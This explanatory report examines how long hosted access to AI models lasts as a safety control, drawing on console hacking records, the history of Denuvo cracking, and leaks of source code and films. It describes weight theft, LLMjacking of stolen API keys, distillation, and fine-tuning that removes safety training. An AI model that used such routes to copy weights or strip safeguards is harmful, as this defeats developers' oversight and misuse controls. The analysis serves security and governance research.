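# How durable is hosted access to AI models as a safety control? The evidence from software leaks, broken copy protection and stolen code

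## What does hosting a model control, and how can that control be lost?

Most of the strongest AI models are available only through hosted access. Their developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep each model on servers that they or their partners run, and customers send requests over the internet. This lets developers charge for every request and keep the model away from rivals. It is also a safety measure, because developers can watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw access from people who abuse the model.

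Some proposals for governing AI rely heavily on that power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, proposes keeping the most capable models off public download because a developer loses its means of controlling any copy that leaves its servers. How well such a plan works depends on how long hosting keeps a model under control. Companies have used copy protection to guard games and films, and secrecy to guard source code and unreleased media, with mixed results. To apply that record to AI, it helps to first establish what a host controls.

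### Weights, requests and downloads

A developer that hosts an AI model is mainly guarding a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of these numbers until the model gives good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

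The hardware needed to run a large model is expensive, but not prohibitively so. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone may download, has about 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running the model at that precision takes at least 11 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly $25,000 each, or 8 chips if the user rounds each weight to one byte. A price of a few hundred thousand dollars would stop most hobbyists, but not a mid-sized company, let alone a state.

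A customer of a hosted model never has access to the model file. The customer's program sends text to the developer's API (application programming interface), which takes requests and returns answers, along with a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The server checks the key and whether the account has used up its quota. A filter may inspect the request and block it. If the request isn't blocked, the server runs the text through the model, and another filter may inspect the answer before it goes out. The developer can also log the exchange and search the logs for patterns of misuse.

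Businesses with confidential data tend to dislike that last step, and developers have looked for a compromise. Anthropic's compromise combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain any customer data, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

Two other arrangements give outsiders a copy of the weights. In a gated download, the developer gives the weights to approved recipients who promise not to pass them on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for downloadable models, suggests letting only credentialed researchers download models that cross a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. The developer's powers after release differ a good deal between hosted access, gated downloads and open-weight models.

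| | Hosted access | Gated download | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The developer and any hosting partners | The developer and approved recipients | Anyone who wants them |
| Can the developer choose the users? | Yes, account by account | Only at the first handover | No |
| Can the developer see or filter requests? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the developer change the safeguards later? | Yes, for all users | Only in new copies | Only in new copies |
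| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | Only if recipients cooperate | No, though it can stop offering new downloads |

A gated download relies on users' promises about how they will use the weights, which are hard to enforce. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military applications, but users allegedly built some anyway. *Beyond the Binary* cites this as a sign that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public.

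Safety training inside the weights is also easy to undo. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety filters removed.

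Removing harmful material from the training data is a partial exception. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that it can be over ten times as effective against this kind of tampering as defences added after training. So a developer can leave some protection in the weights it releases, but it has to get that protection right beforehand.

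### The case for structured access

Shevlane (2022) set out the safety argument for hosting in *Structured Access*. Like other software, a file of model weights is both information that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool they can use. A developer that publishes the file gives away both. Under structured access, people can use the tool without getting the information needed to rebuild or modify it.

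Shevlane argued that publishers of "how to" knowledge cannot share most of it and hold back only the dangerous part, because users know either too little to run the software at all or enough to do what they like with it. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive replies and so released the model without the final piece of code that produces text. Some users could do nothing with it, while others found substitute code online and could run the complete chatbot. Publication has two further drawbacks, he argued. The publisher cannot take information back, and recipients can pass it on. The second drawback applies directly to gated downloads.

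Hosting avoids these problems by allowing what Shevlane called use controls, which are rules about who may use the system and for what. The developer can vet applicants, give users different levels of access, cap the number of requests, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. His main example was GPT-3, a text model from OpenAI. OpenAI generally allowed some applications, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged uses like writing social media posts case by case. It would be very hard to train such distinctions into the weights, but a company that can see what its customers are doing can enforce them as rules, and can revise the rules when they turn out badly. Shevlane's shorter piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A developer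 that learns of serious harm from a hosted model can restrict or withdraw it.

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, worldwide after a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. But some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept their preview access, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

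Shevlane raised the objection that hosting concentrates power in the hands of developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access instead. In this episode a government did set them, and the European agency's experience suggests that this can transfer the power to a government without making it less concentrated.

Shevlane also considered sending users a protected copy to run on their own machines. A developer could obscure the model's structure, encrypt the weights so that they work only with a secret key, or make the model so sensitive that any change to the weights ruins its performance. These methods resemble DRM (digital rights management), the technical locks on software or media that the customer already holds. Shevlane called this approach "an uphill struggle". The model runs on hardware the user controls, so a determined user can try to break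 the protection, and the developer cannot directly see what happens. He accepted it mainly where there is no alternative, as in self-driving cars that cannot count on an internet connection.

The argument is persuasive as a comparison between two ways of deploying a model, but it doesn't address how long the better one lasts. Shevlane assumed that the developer would defend its servers against theft, and he suggested quotas to stop users from copying a model through its answers. Structured access depends on both protections, and either can fail.

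### Four ways to lose control

The most obvious way to lose control of a hosted model is for someone to copy its weights. In October 2026 Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. The breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks sells access to open models, so these were presumably customers' own adapted versions rather than a closed developer's main model, and incomplete weights may be of little use. But the case shows that an intruder can reach companies' files through their hosting provider, without breaking into the companies themselves. If an outsider obtains a complete copy of a model, the developer cannot reverse the loss. It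 can change its passwords, go to court or release a better model, but the copy will still run on any suitable machine without the host's filters.

A host can also lose control while the weights stay in place, if someone uses the model without permission. Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, amid concern that hackers could exploit it. By 24 April, *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) had reported that a small group of unauthorized users had gained access.

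Criminals also trade in stolen access, a business known as LLMjacking (from "large language model"). Fireworks linked its October intruder to a group in that business, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to find and take over exposed models. If a developer notices this kind of loss, it can largely reverse it by cancelling the key or closing the account, but the intruders keep whatever they produced in the meantime.

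A competitor can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. This requires only a large number of ordinary-looking requests. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six China-based companies of distilling the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer can block the accounts involved to stop them from collecting more answers, but it cannot recall the answers already collected or the model trained on them.

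Finally, others may build an equally capable model on their own and release its weights. No security has failed, and the hosted model's developer still has full control of its own model, but it can no longer decide who gets the capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the open-weight models DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen as performing comparably to leading closed models, and puts the best closed models' lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

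The gap has been even smaller on some dangerous skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own tests from August 2025, in which its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. A developer cannot reverse a rival's release. This kind of loss can be hard to tell from distillation, since a rival may do most of the work independently and still train partly on answers from another developer's model.

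### Durability, and what an absence of leaks can show

The durability of hosted access is the time from the day a model is ready for use until the developer loses control of it. There are four kinds of loss, so each model has four such times, and they can be far apart. If any kind of loss counted, the durability of Mythos would be a few weeks at most because of an intrusion that Anthropic could end by shutting off access, whether or not anyone had copied the weights. It makes more sense to consider each kind of loss separately and to worry most about those that a developer cannot undo.

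Of the ways to lose control of a model, copying is the hardest to put a date on, because the original file stays in place. The owner may find out only after a delay, so even if no leak has come to light by today, the weights may have been copied long ago.

The Fireworks breach gives some idea of how large D can be even when a company already knows it has been hacked. Fireworks detected the intruder on 6 October and at first said it had no evidence of access to customer models. An outside security firm joined the investigation, and on 9 November, 34 days after detecting the intruder, Fireworks disclosed that the attacker had reached incomplete weights.

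Fireworks' customers also had to revise their view of the incident. Notion, a software company, reports in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that it heard on 2 November about a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and two days later it confirmed the final dataset, which included transcripts of customers' AI chats. The group that Fireworks blamed sells what it steals, and such sales tend to be noticed eventually, but an intelligence service that wanted a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

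When people say a model has not leaked, they usually mean that nobody has reported a leak. Even if the weights are secure, the model may not be under control. Strangers can run up bills on stolen keys, and anyone may be able to download an open-weight model of equal ability from a public website. The host may also never check what its customers are doing, in which case the developer has the means of control but is not using them.

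The two claims also need different evidence. To show that a model has not leaked, a developer needs records of who has had access to the file and what data has left its network. Showing that the model is under control requires knowing who is using it and for what, and whether people the developer has turned away can get the same help elsewhere.

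## How long has copy protection lasted on software and media that customers hold?

Failures of copy protection are much easier to date than thefts of secret files, because the people who break copy protection usually publish the result and take credit for it, whereas a stolen file can stay secret for years. Copy protection therefore provides an unusually clear record of how long companies have kept control of products they wanted to sell, not give away.

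Copy protection puts companies at a disadvantage because they have to give customers the means to unlock what they sell. A film publisher, for example, encrypts the film on a disc so that nobody can watch it without the key. But the customer has paid to watch it, so the player has to contain the key, the program that applies the key and, for a moment, the decrypted picture. In ordinary cryptography, a sender and a receiver keep a secret from an outsider, but with digital rights management (DRM), the receiver is also the person the publisher is trying to keep out. That person has the encrypted film, the key and as much time as they like.

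Manufacturers respond by hiding the key inside a chip, scrambling the program that uses it, or building devices that run only software the manufacturer has approved. These measures raise the skill needed to break the protection, but only for the first person to succeed, because everyone else can download that person's unlocked copy or the tool that made it.

### The darknet argument

In 2002, four Microsoft researchers turned this observation into a general argument about why copy protection fails. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the networks and technologies that people use to share digital content, from file-sharing programs to copied CDs passed between friends. (The word now usually means hidden websites.) They made three assumptions:

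1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed object in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy an object if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

Biddle and colleagues' argument depends mostly on the assumption that a few people, possibly experts, will defeat any copy protection. These people can be a tiny fraction of users. If only one buyer in a million can break a game's copy protection, a game that sells five million copies will still reach about five such buyers. Biddle and colleagues also noted that an object can leak before it is protected.

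The assumption about interest helps explain why some weak systems last. Biddle and colleagues estimated that the DRM of their day typically held for "months to years". They thought it lasted because few people wanted the content and those who did could get unprotected copies elsewhere, not because it was well engineered.

How long copy protection lasts depends partly on connection speeds, which its designers don't control. CSS, the encryption on DVDs, was the only system of the time that protected valuable content. According to Biddle and colleagues, it was broken very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections made it practical to share films online.

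If all three assumptions hold, a single escaped copy will reach everyone who wants one, and DRM can only delay the escape. The value of that delay depends on how quickly copies spread. Biddle and colleagues wrote that even sophisticated DRM would achieve nothing if sharing were instant and universal, but that even poor DRM would work well if people could swap files only within small, isolated groups of friends, because each group would need its own expert to break the protection.

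Designers of DRM expect attackers to break into some devices, and they try to keep a break on one device from working on all the others. The paper calls this failure "break once, break everywhere", and its main example is CSS. People shared the code that defeated CSS on websites and newsgroups and printed it on T-shirts. Satellite television has a similar weakness because millions of homes may need the same key to decode one broadcast. Operators limit the damage by changing the key every few seconds. Even when a break works on only one device, the owner of that device can still unlock its content and share it.

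Publishers can also try to trace the source of a leak by hiding a mark in each copy that identifies its buyer, a method called fingerprinting. Buyers who compare several copies can often damage the marks, and Biddle and colleagues doubted that a court would readily accept a mark as proof. Fingerprinting looks more promising for a gated download, because it has a short list of known recipients.

Biddle and colleagues limit their argument to "widely distributed" files, meaning those distributed on a mass market to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. They exclude military and industrial secrets. The weights of a hosted model are much closer to an industrial secret than to a DVD, because customers never receive them.

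The argument also doesn't include an estimate of how long the first break will take. "A fraction of users" could mean a thousand people who can break the protection in a weekend, or two people who need a year to do it.

### How long game consoles and other devices held out

Some of the best figures come from hackers. In December 2010, the group fail0verflow gave a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a German hacker conference, about breaking the security of Sony's PlayStation 3. The slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), compare how long various devices had lasted. Most of these devices were meant to run only "signed" software, which carries a cryptographic mark that only the manufacturer can produce. "Homebrew" means programs that owners write for themselves.

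| Device | Launch | Main protection | Time to first break | What the hackers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dbox2 (television set-top box) | 2000 | Signed operating system | 3 months | Linux |
| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted start-up | 12 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox | 2001 | Encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| iPod | 2001 | Checksum | Under 12 months | Linux |
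| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | Homebrew |
| PSP | 2004 | Signed start-up and programs | 2 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | As on the Xbox, plus encrypted memory, a hypervisor and one-way fuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Encrypted and signed start-up and programs, a hypervisor, fuses and an isolated processor | 4 years | Homebrew, piracy |
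| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux |
| Apple TV | 2007 | Signed start-up program | 2 weeks | Linux |
| iPhone | 2007 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 11 days | Homebrew, use with other phone networks |
| iPad | 2010 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 1 day | Homebrew |

(A hypervisor is a program that runs beneath the operating system and supervises it. The fuses stop owners from going back to older, weaker versions of the system software.)

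The median device's protection in this table lasted three or four months, and eleven of the twelve devices had theirs broken within about a year. The mean is over eight months, but the PlayStation 3 accounts for nearly half of the total time. Its protection lasted more than a thousand times as long as the iPad's.

The dates in the table are approximate, and a nearly identical table in *Playstation 3 Hacking* lists a month for the iPhone instead of 11 days. The table also includes only devices that interested hackers, so it is a better guide to how long a lock lasts under attack than to how long the average lock lasts.

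Very few of these hackers wanted free games. For every device except the PlayStation 3, fail0verflow listed the hackers' aims as running Linux, running homebrew or freeing a phone from its network. Piracy, or the free decoding of pay television, still followed in ten of the twelve cases. When a lock blocks harmless uses, people with no interest in piracy have a reason to break it, and pirates can then use their work.

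But not every owner takes advantage of a break. By fail0verflow's count, Nintendo had sold 73 million Wiis, and about a million people used the Homebrew Channel, the main program for running unapproved software. That is between 1 and 2 percent of consoles. Nintendo had issued nine updates to the Wii's system software in three years, but some 30 million consoles still had a vulnerable bootloader, the program that starts the machine.

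### Why the PlayStation 3 lasted four years

There are two explanations for the PlayStation 3's long life, and they have quite different implications for anyone designing a lock.

*Playstation 3 Hacking*, written while the console was still unbroken, attributes its resistance to the engineering. It finds a "pretty clear" correlation between the quality of a device's security and the time hackers needed to defeat it. Microsoft, for example, added several layers of protection to the second Xbox, which lasted three times as long as the first.

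Fail0verflow attributed the PlayStation 3's long resistance to a lack of interest in breaking it. Sony originally let owners install Linux on the console, which gave hobbyists most of what they wanted. It then released a slimmer model without that feature and, after a hacker known as Geohot attacked the console, removed the feature from older machines too. Marcan, one of the speakers, wrote in a comment on Slashdot (2010) that nobody who knew what they were doing had cared about breaking the console while it ran Linux. The group's slides therefore give a second figure of 12 months for the PlayStation 3, counted from when Sony closed it to Linux. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* also reports that the group said the removal of Linux was its motive.

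The details support fail0verflow's account, although hackers may be inclined to belittle a system they have just broken. Each of Sony's signatures should have used a different number, but Sony reused the same one. Another commenter on Slashdot explained that anyone who noticed this could calculate Sony's private key from two signatures almost immediately. A mistake this basic seems unlikely to have survived four years of determined attack.

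The correlation between engineering and how long protection lasted is also weaker than it looks. fail0verflow's table lists the same protection for the GameCube and the Wii, yet one lasted twelve times as long as the other. The iPhone and iPad had signed and encrypted software, but their protection was broken within days.

Still, even the shorter figure of 12 months ties the PlayStation 3 with the GameCube and the Xbox 360 at the top of the list. Some months of its survival were probably due to good engineering, and the other three years to a contented user base. A long record of survival can therefore be mistaken for strong security. The PlayStation 3's four years without a break were mostly evidence that few people had tried to break it, as became clear when people's motives changed.

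### Denuvo, 2014 to 2026

Denuvo is a DRM system for PC games, owned by the security company Irdeto. Publishers add it to a game before release, and the game then checks that it is running on a licensed machine. Crackers have been trying to break Denuvo for twelve years, so it is a useful test of whether a manufacturer can defeat them by continually improving its protection.

Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* gives most of the chronology below.

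| Period | How long Denuvo held |
|---|---|
| 2014, first version | About a month |
| 2016 version | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Less than a day for many new games |
| 2018 to 2019 | Weeks or months per game, until crackers fully broke the new version in 2019 |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games stayed uncracked, and the rest fell well after release |
| 2026 | Hours for some major releases |

Denuvo's copy protection improved, crackers caught up, and Denuvo improved again, so there is no steady trend in how long it lasts. In October 2017, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) said that a single day of protection made the product "commercially useless". A few years later, Denuvo was in its most successful period so far.

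A console manufacturer's copy protection depends for years on hardware it has already sold, whereas Denuvo can put a new version into next month's game. Denuvo can therefore recover after pirates break one version, but this does little for games that are already out, since pirates keep the copies they have.

The years from 2020 to 2025 are the best evidence against a simple reading of the darknet argument. Millions of people wanted these games and had fast connections, but most of the games stayed locked. Tom's Hardware attributes this to a shortage of crackers. Apparently only two people were actively working on Denuvo, first Empress and then voices38. The work took rare skill and a lot of patience and free time, and it paid little or nothing. Biddle and colleagues were right that some users could break the lock, but there were too few of them to crack most of the games.

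This scarcity ended quickly after December 2025, when a collective called MKDev demonstrated a new method called a hypervisor bypass on the game *Persona 5 Royal* and published documentation. Other groups adopted the method within weeks. Pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its release and *Crimson Desert* on its first day. TechSpot reported that one group, DenuvOwO, was releasing tens of bypasses a day for older games.

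PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games* reports that by about April 2026, a popular forum for tracking cracks listed every non-VR game protected by Denuvo as cracked or bypassed. Pirates had a working copy of Capcom's *Pragmata* two days before it went on sale.

A bypass is less convenient than a crack, which removes or disables the protection in the game itself. A bypass leaves the game mostly intact and requires users to turn off some of Windows' own security features. Tom's Hardware warns that this could expose hundreds of thousands of computers to attack, and some well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry the bypasses until the bypass developers dropped the riskiest requirements. In March, Irdeto promised stronger versions of Denuvo that would not slow games down.

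The collapse also complicates averaging the lifetimes of Denuvo games. Games that had been safe for years lost their protection in the same few months because they all relied on the same product, so they are closer to one case than to dozens. Counting each game separately would overstate the evidence both that the protection lasts and that it fails.

### What a few weeks of protection were worth to publishers

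Publishers keep paying for copy protection even if it usually fails. The best available explanation comes from William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, who studied how much revenue games lost when crackers defeated Denuvo.

Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022 on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. Some were cracked almost at once, some after weeks or months, and some stayed uncracked throughout, so he could compare cracked games with similar uncracked ones in each week after release. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* explains that he used new Steam reviews and player counts as proxies for sales because publishers rarely disclose sales figures.

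The comparison would be misleading if crackers targeted a particular kind of game. For example, if they always attacked the biggest hits first, games cracked early would tend to have high sales, and piracy would appear to do less damage than it did.

WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives the main results:

| When crackers broke the game | Estimated loss of total revenue |
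|---|---|
| In the week of release | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

If a game would earn $100 million with its protection intact, a crack in the first week would cost the publisher about $20 million, and a crack in the sixth week about $5 million. Six weeks of protection would therefore save about three-quarters of that $20 million, and twelve weeks would save nearly all of it. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports Volckmann's conclusion that "there is little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", by which he meant for more than three months.

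The loss shrinks because most people who will pay full price for a game buy it soon after release, so a crack that arrives three months later displaces few sales.

The widely quoted figure of 20 percent is approximate. Slashdot gives the average loss as 19 percent. According to heise online's *Games*, revenue fell by an average of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent over the first twelve weeks. An average below the median suggests that some games lost very little or did better than their uncracked counterparts.

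The study's main weakness is that it uses reviews and player counts in place of sales figures. This works only if both measures rise and fall with sales in the same way for cracked and uncracked games. That assumption could fail if, for example, news of a crack prompted many angry reviews about DRM from people who had bought the game months earlier.

The study also measures how much a crack costs a publisher, not how much the publisher gains overall by using Denuvo. Publishers pay for Denuvo and spend time fitting it into their games. Some players blame it for poor performance, and some refuse to buy any game that has it. Volckmann compared Denuvo games with one another, so the comparison would miss sales that Denuvo itself drove away. Several publishers have removed Denuvo from their games, sometimes around release day, as with *Doom Eternal*, and sometimes much later. By some reports they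 pay for it monthly or per activation, which would give them another reason to drop it once the early sales are over.

Finally, the data stop in 2022. Same-day bypasses have since become common, but a bypass that requires users to lower their computer's defences may attract fewer people than the clean cracks in Volckmann's sample did. The 20 percent estimate could therefore be too high for a game that pirates bypassed on its release day in 2026.

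With those reservations, the study explains why copy protection that usually fails can still be worth buying. A publisher needs it to last about three months, but a dangerous AI capability may be just as dangerous after three months as on the first day.

### What the law has added

Since 1998, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) has made it illegal in the United States to break a digital lock on copyrighted work or to distribute tools for doing so. Despite this law, the code that broke DVD encryption spread around the world.

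Legal action worked better against the services that people used to find pirated files. Biddle and colleagues describe how, in the late 1990s, copyright owners sent threatening letters to the universities and companies whose servers held music collections, and the collections soon disappeared from the mainstream. Napster, which appeared in 1999, stored no music and let users copy songs directly from one another. But it kept a central index of which songs each user had, and courts ordered it first to block certain searches and then to police its whole network. The number of users fell as the selection of songs shrank.

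Later networks such as Gnutella removed the central index as well. Biddle and colleagues thought even these were less robust than they looked, because a small minority of users supplied most of the files, and those users were not anonymous, so lawyers could find them. If legal action did close the big networks, Biddle and colleagues expected people to keep sharing files within groups of friends, where outsiders would have trouble seeing it.

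In September 2026, Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. As far as Van der Sar knew, it was the first time Denuvo had sued a cracker in the United States. Voices38 makes traditional cracks, which don't require users to weaken Windows security, and had released five of them in one day earlier that month.

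Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of the games, so it relied on the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks. It asked for damages and an order barring voices38 from cracking any current or future Denuvo game. Denuvo didn't know who voices38 was when it sued, so its complaint lists a Reddit account, a Discord ID and seven Steam profiles that it believed belonged to the cracker. Steam might have payment details, because a cracker has to buy a game before cracking it. Wilson reports in *Denuvo seeks to unmask 'voices38' in ongoing DRM-cracking lawsuit* that Denuvo began trying to identify the cracker a few weeks later.

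The lawsuit's clearest early effect was on a different group, DenuvOwO, a prolific maker of hypervisor bypasses that shut down in late September. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a member cited legal action as a concern. GamesRadar+'s *Facing lawsuit from Denuvo, pirate who cracked the anti-piracy tool* reports that voices38 promised to crack Denuvo again. The list of 26 games was already out of date when Denuvo filed it, because voices38 had since released more cracks.

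So the threat of a lawsuit can slow the supply of new cracks, especially when only a few people can make them. If Denuvo had scared off Empress in the early 2020s, its protection might have gone almost unchallenged for a while. By September 2026 this would have been much harder to achieve, because MKDev had published its documentation nine months earlier. A court can order a cracker to stop work, but other people can still read the instructions, and games already unlocked will stay unlocked.

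## How often do companies lose code and media they keep to themselves?

Companies don't normally give customers their source code (the text programmers write, which other software turns into a program customers can run) or their unreleased films. This makes both a closer comparison for a hosted model's weights than copy-protected games and discs. An outsider who wants a copy has to break in, find someone with access who will share it, or wait for the company to make a mistake.

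### Five leaks of source code

| Leak | How the code got out | What became public | Age of the material | Could outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Half-Life 2*, 2003 | Intrusion | Source code and other game files | Weeks | Yes, as an unfinished game |
| Windows NT 4.0 and 2000, 2004 | Partner | 30,915 files | About 3.5 years | No |
| Windows XP and Server 2003, 2020 | Unknown | 42.9 gigabytes, including older leaks | Up to 19 years for XP | Yes, with some parts missing |
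| Nintendo, 2020 | Intrusion, possibly also a contractor | Code for several consoles, prototypes, internal documents | About 2 years to 3 decades | Some prototypes and unreleased games |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Mistake | About 1,900 files, 512,000 lines | Current | Yes, but not the AI models it relies on |

In September 2003, someone stole the source code of *Half-Life 2*, a game that Valve had not yet released. Valve's co-founder, Gabe Newell, described the theft in a post for fans, which the law firm Pinsent Masons reproduced. Someone started reading his email around 11 September. His computer behaved so strangely that he wiped it, although he could find no virus. The source code was copied about a week after the intrusion began. Valve also found keystroke recorders on several machines. The attacker had apparently customised them for Valve, and ordinary virus scanners missed them.

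The intruder, a German fan named Axel Gembe, took more than code from Valve. Kotaku Australia reports that people were able to build a working, unfinished version of the game, although early coverage said that the stolen code lacked the levels and graphics needed to play it. Gembe later said that he had shared the code in confidence with someone who then leaked it, according to Techgage.

The Windows leak of February 2004 came from outside Microsoft. Fisher (2004), in *Experts Ponder Fallout From Windows Code Theft*, reported that the leaked files contained references to Mainsoft, a Microsoft partner with access to Windows source code since 1994. eWeek's *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (2004) traced the files to a Linux computer that Mainsoft used for development and dated them to July 2000. Microsoft (2004) denied any breach of its own network in a statement that did not name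 Mainsoft. But Thurrott (2004), in *Microsoft updates code leak statement, fingers Mainsoft*, reported that the company had separately acknowledged Mainsoft as the source.

Accounts of the leak's size conflict. eWeek's *Windows Crown Jewels Leaked to the Web?* cited a report that 13.5 million lines had leaked, and put the whole of Windows NT 4.0 at about 16.5 million. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Fisher's description of the leak as a "tiny fraction" of the code. Microsoft said that nobody could build a running version of Windows from the leaked code, according to Directions on Microsoft (2004).

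Incomplete code can still help attackers. Within four days of learning about the leak, Microsoft was investigating a way to attack its Internet Explorer browser that someone had allegedly discovered by studying the files. Microsoft had already found the flaw itself and fixed it in the newest version, but customers on several older systems needed to upgrade.

The source code for Windows XP stayed private much longer. Someone posted it on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in September 2020, when XP was 19 years old and Microsoft had not supported it for six years. An outsider soon compiled it into a working operating system, although a few components were missing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked, Posted to 4chan (Update, It Works)* (2020).

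Microsoft had shared Windows XP's source code with governments and other organisations before it leaked publicly in 2020, nineteen years after XP's release. Commenters in the 4chan thread said that people had been passing the code around privately for years, as HotHardware's *Windows XP Source Code Allegedly Leaked Online Via 4chan* reports. If so, Microsoft lost control of the code well before 2020, and the nineteen-year figure overstates how long it stayed secret.

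An intruder got into Nintendo's servers in 2018, but most of the material that people linked to him didn't reach 4chan until 2020 and 2021. Intruders broke into Game Freak, which develops the Pokémon games, in August 2024, and by October people were sharing stolen material online, reportedly including source code for unreleased games.

### Why a leak of code differs from a leak of weights

Anthropic's leak in March 2026 is the only one of the five that involves an AI company, and it exposed the source code of a program, Claude Code, rather than a model. Customers install Claude Code on their own computers and use it to send requests to Anthropic's models, as heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026) explains. Companies usually scramble such programs before publishing them so that customers can run the code but not easily read it. Anthropic accidentally included a source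 map, a file that can be used to reverse the scrambling.

GitHub users had made more than 40,000 copies of the files by the time Anthropic removed them, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging the release and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Anyone could study how the program worked but still needed access to Anthropic's servers to use its models.

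Every customer already had the program in scrambled form, so this leak resembles broken copy protection as much as a stolen secret. It is better evidence about Anthropic's release procedures than about how well the company protects its model weights.

Online services are also hard to copy from their code alone. An intruder stole the source code of Twitch, the video-streaming site, in 2021, and code from the Russian search company Yandex appeared online in 2023. Neither leak is known to have led to a working copy of the service. A rival would also need data, many machines and users willing to switch.

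A model's weights are much closer to a finished product than leaked code is, because a thief doesn't have to reconstruct missing parts or attract an audience. So a leak of weights would probably do more damage than most code leaks have.

The loss of model weights may also be less likely than the loss of source code. Programmers read and change source code every day, so copies sit on many laptops and often at partner companies. Most of an AI developer's staff can work by sending requests to a model, as customers do, without a copy of the weights. A careful AI developer would probably lose its weights less often than companies have lost source code, though a loss would probably do more harm.

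### How films leaked before the public could buy them

Film studios, like AI developers, must keep a valuable file secret while many people work with it. Researchers can list every major film from a given period and check which ones leaked, which nobody can do for source code.

For *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process* (2003), Byers, Cranor and colleagues searched for pirated copies of 312 films that appeared in the US box office top 50 between January 2002 and June 2003. They used a website that indexed pirated films, downloaded about 5 percent of each copy they found, and asked people to look for signs of its origin. This gave them 285 usable samples from 183 films.

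They attributed 220 of the samples, or 77 percent, to industry insiders. A copy counted as an insider leak if it met any of these conditions:

- It appeared before the film reached cinemas.
- It showed signs of unfinished editing, such as frequent microphones in shot.
- It carried a watermark or industry text, such as a notice to awards judges.
- It combined good camera footage of a cinema screen with sound that apparently came straight from the projector, and it appeared before the home release.
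- It plainly came from a DVD or videotape that was not yet on sale.

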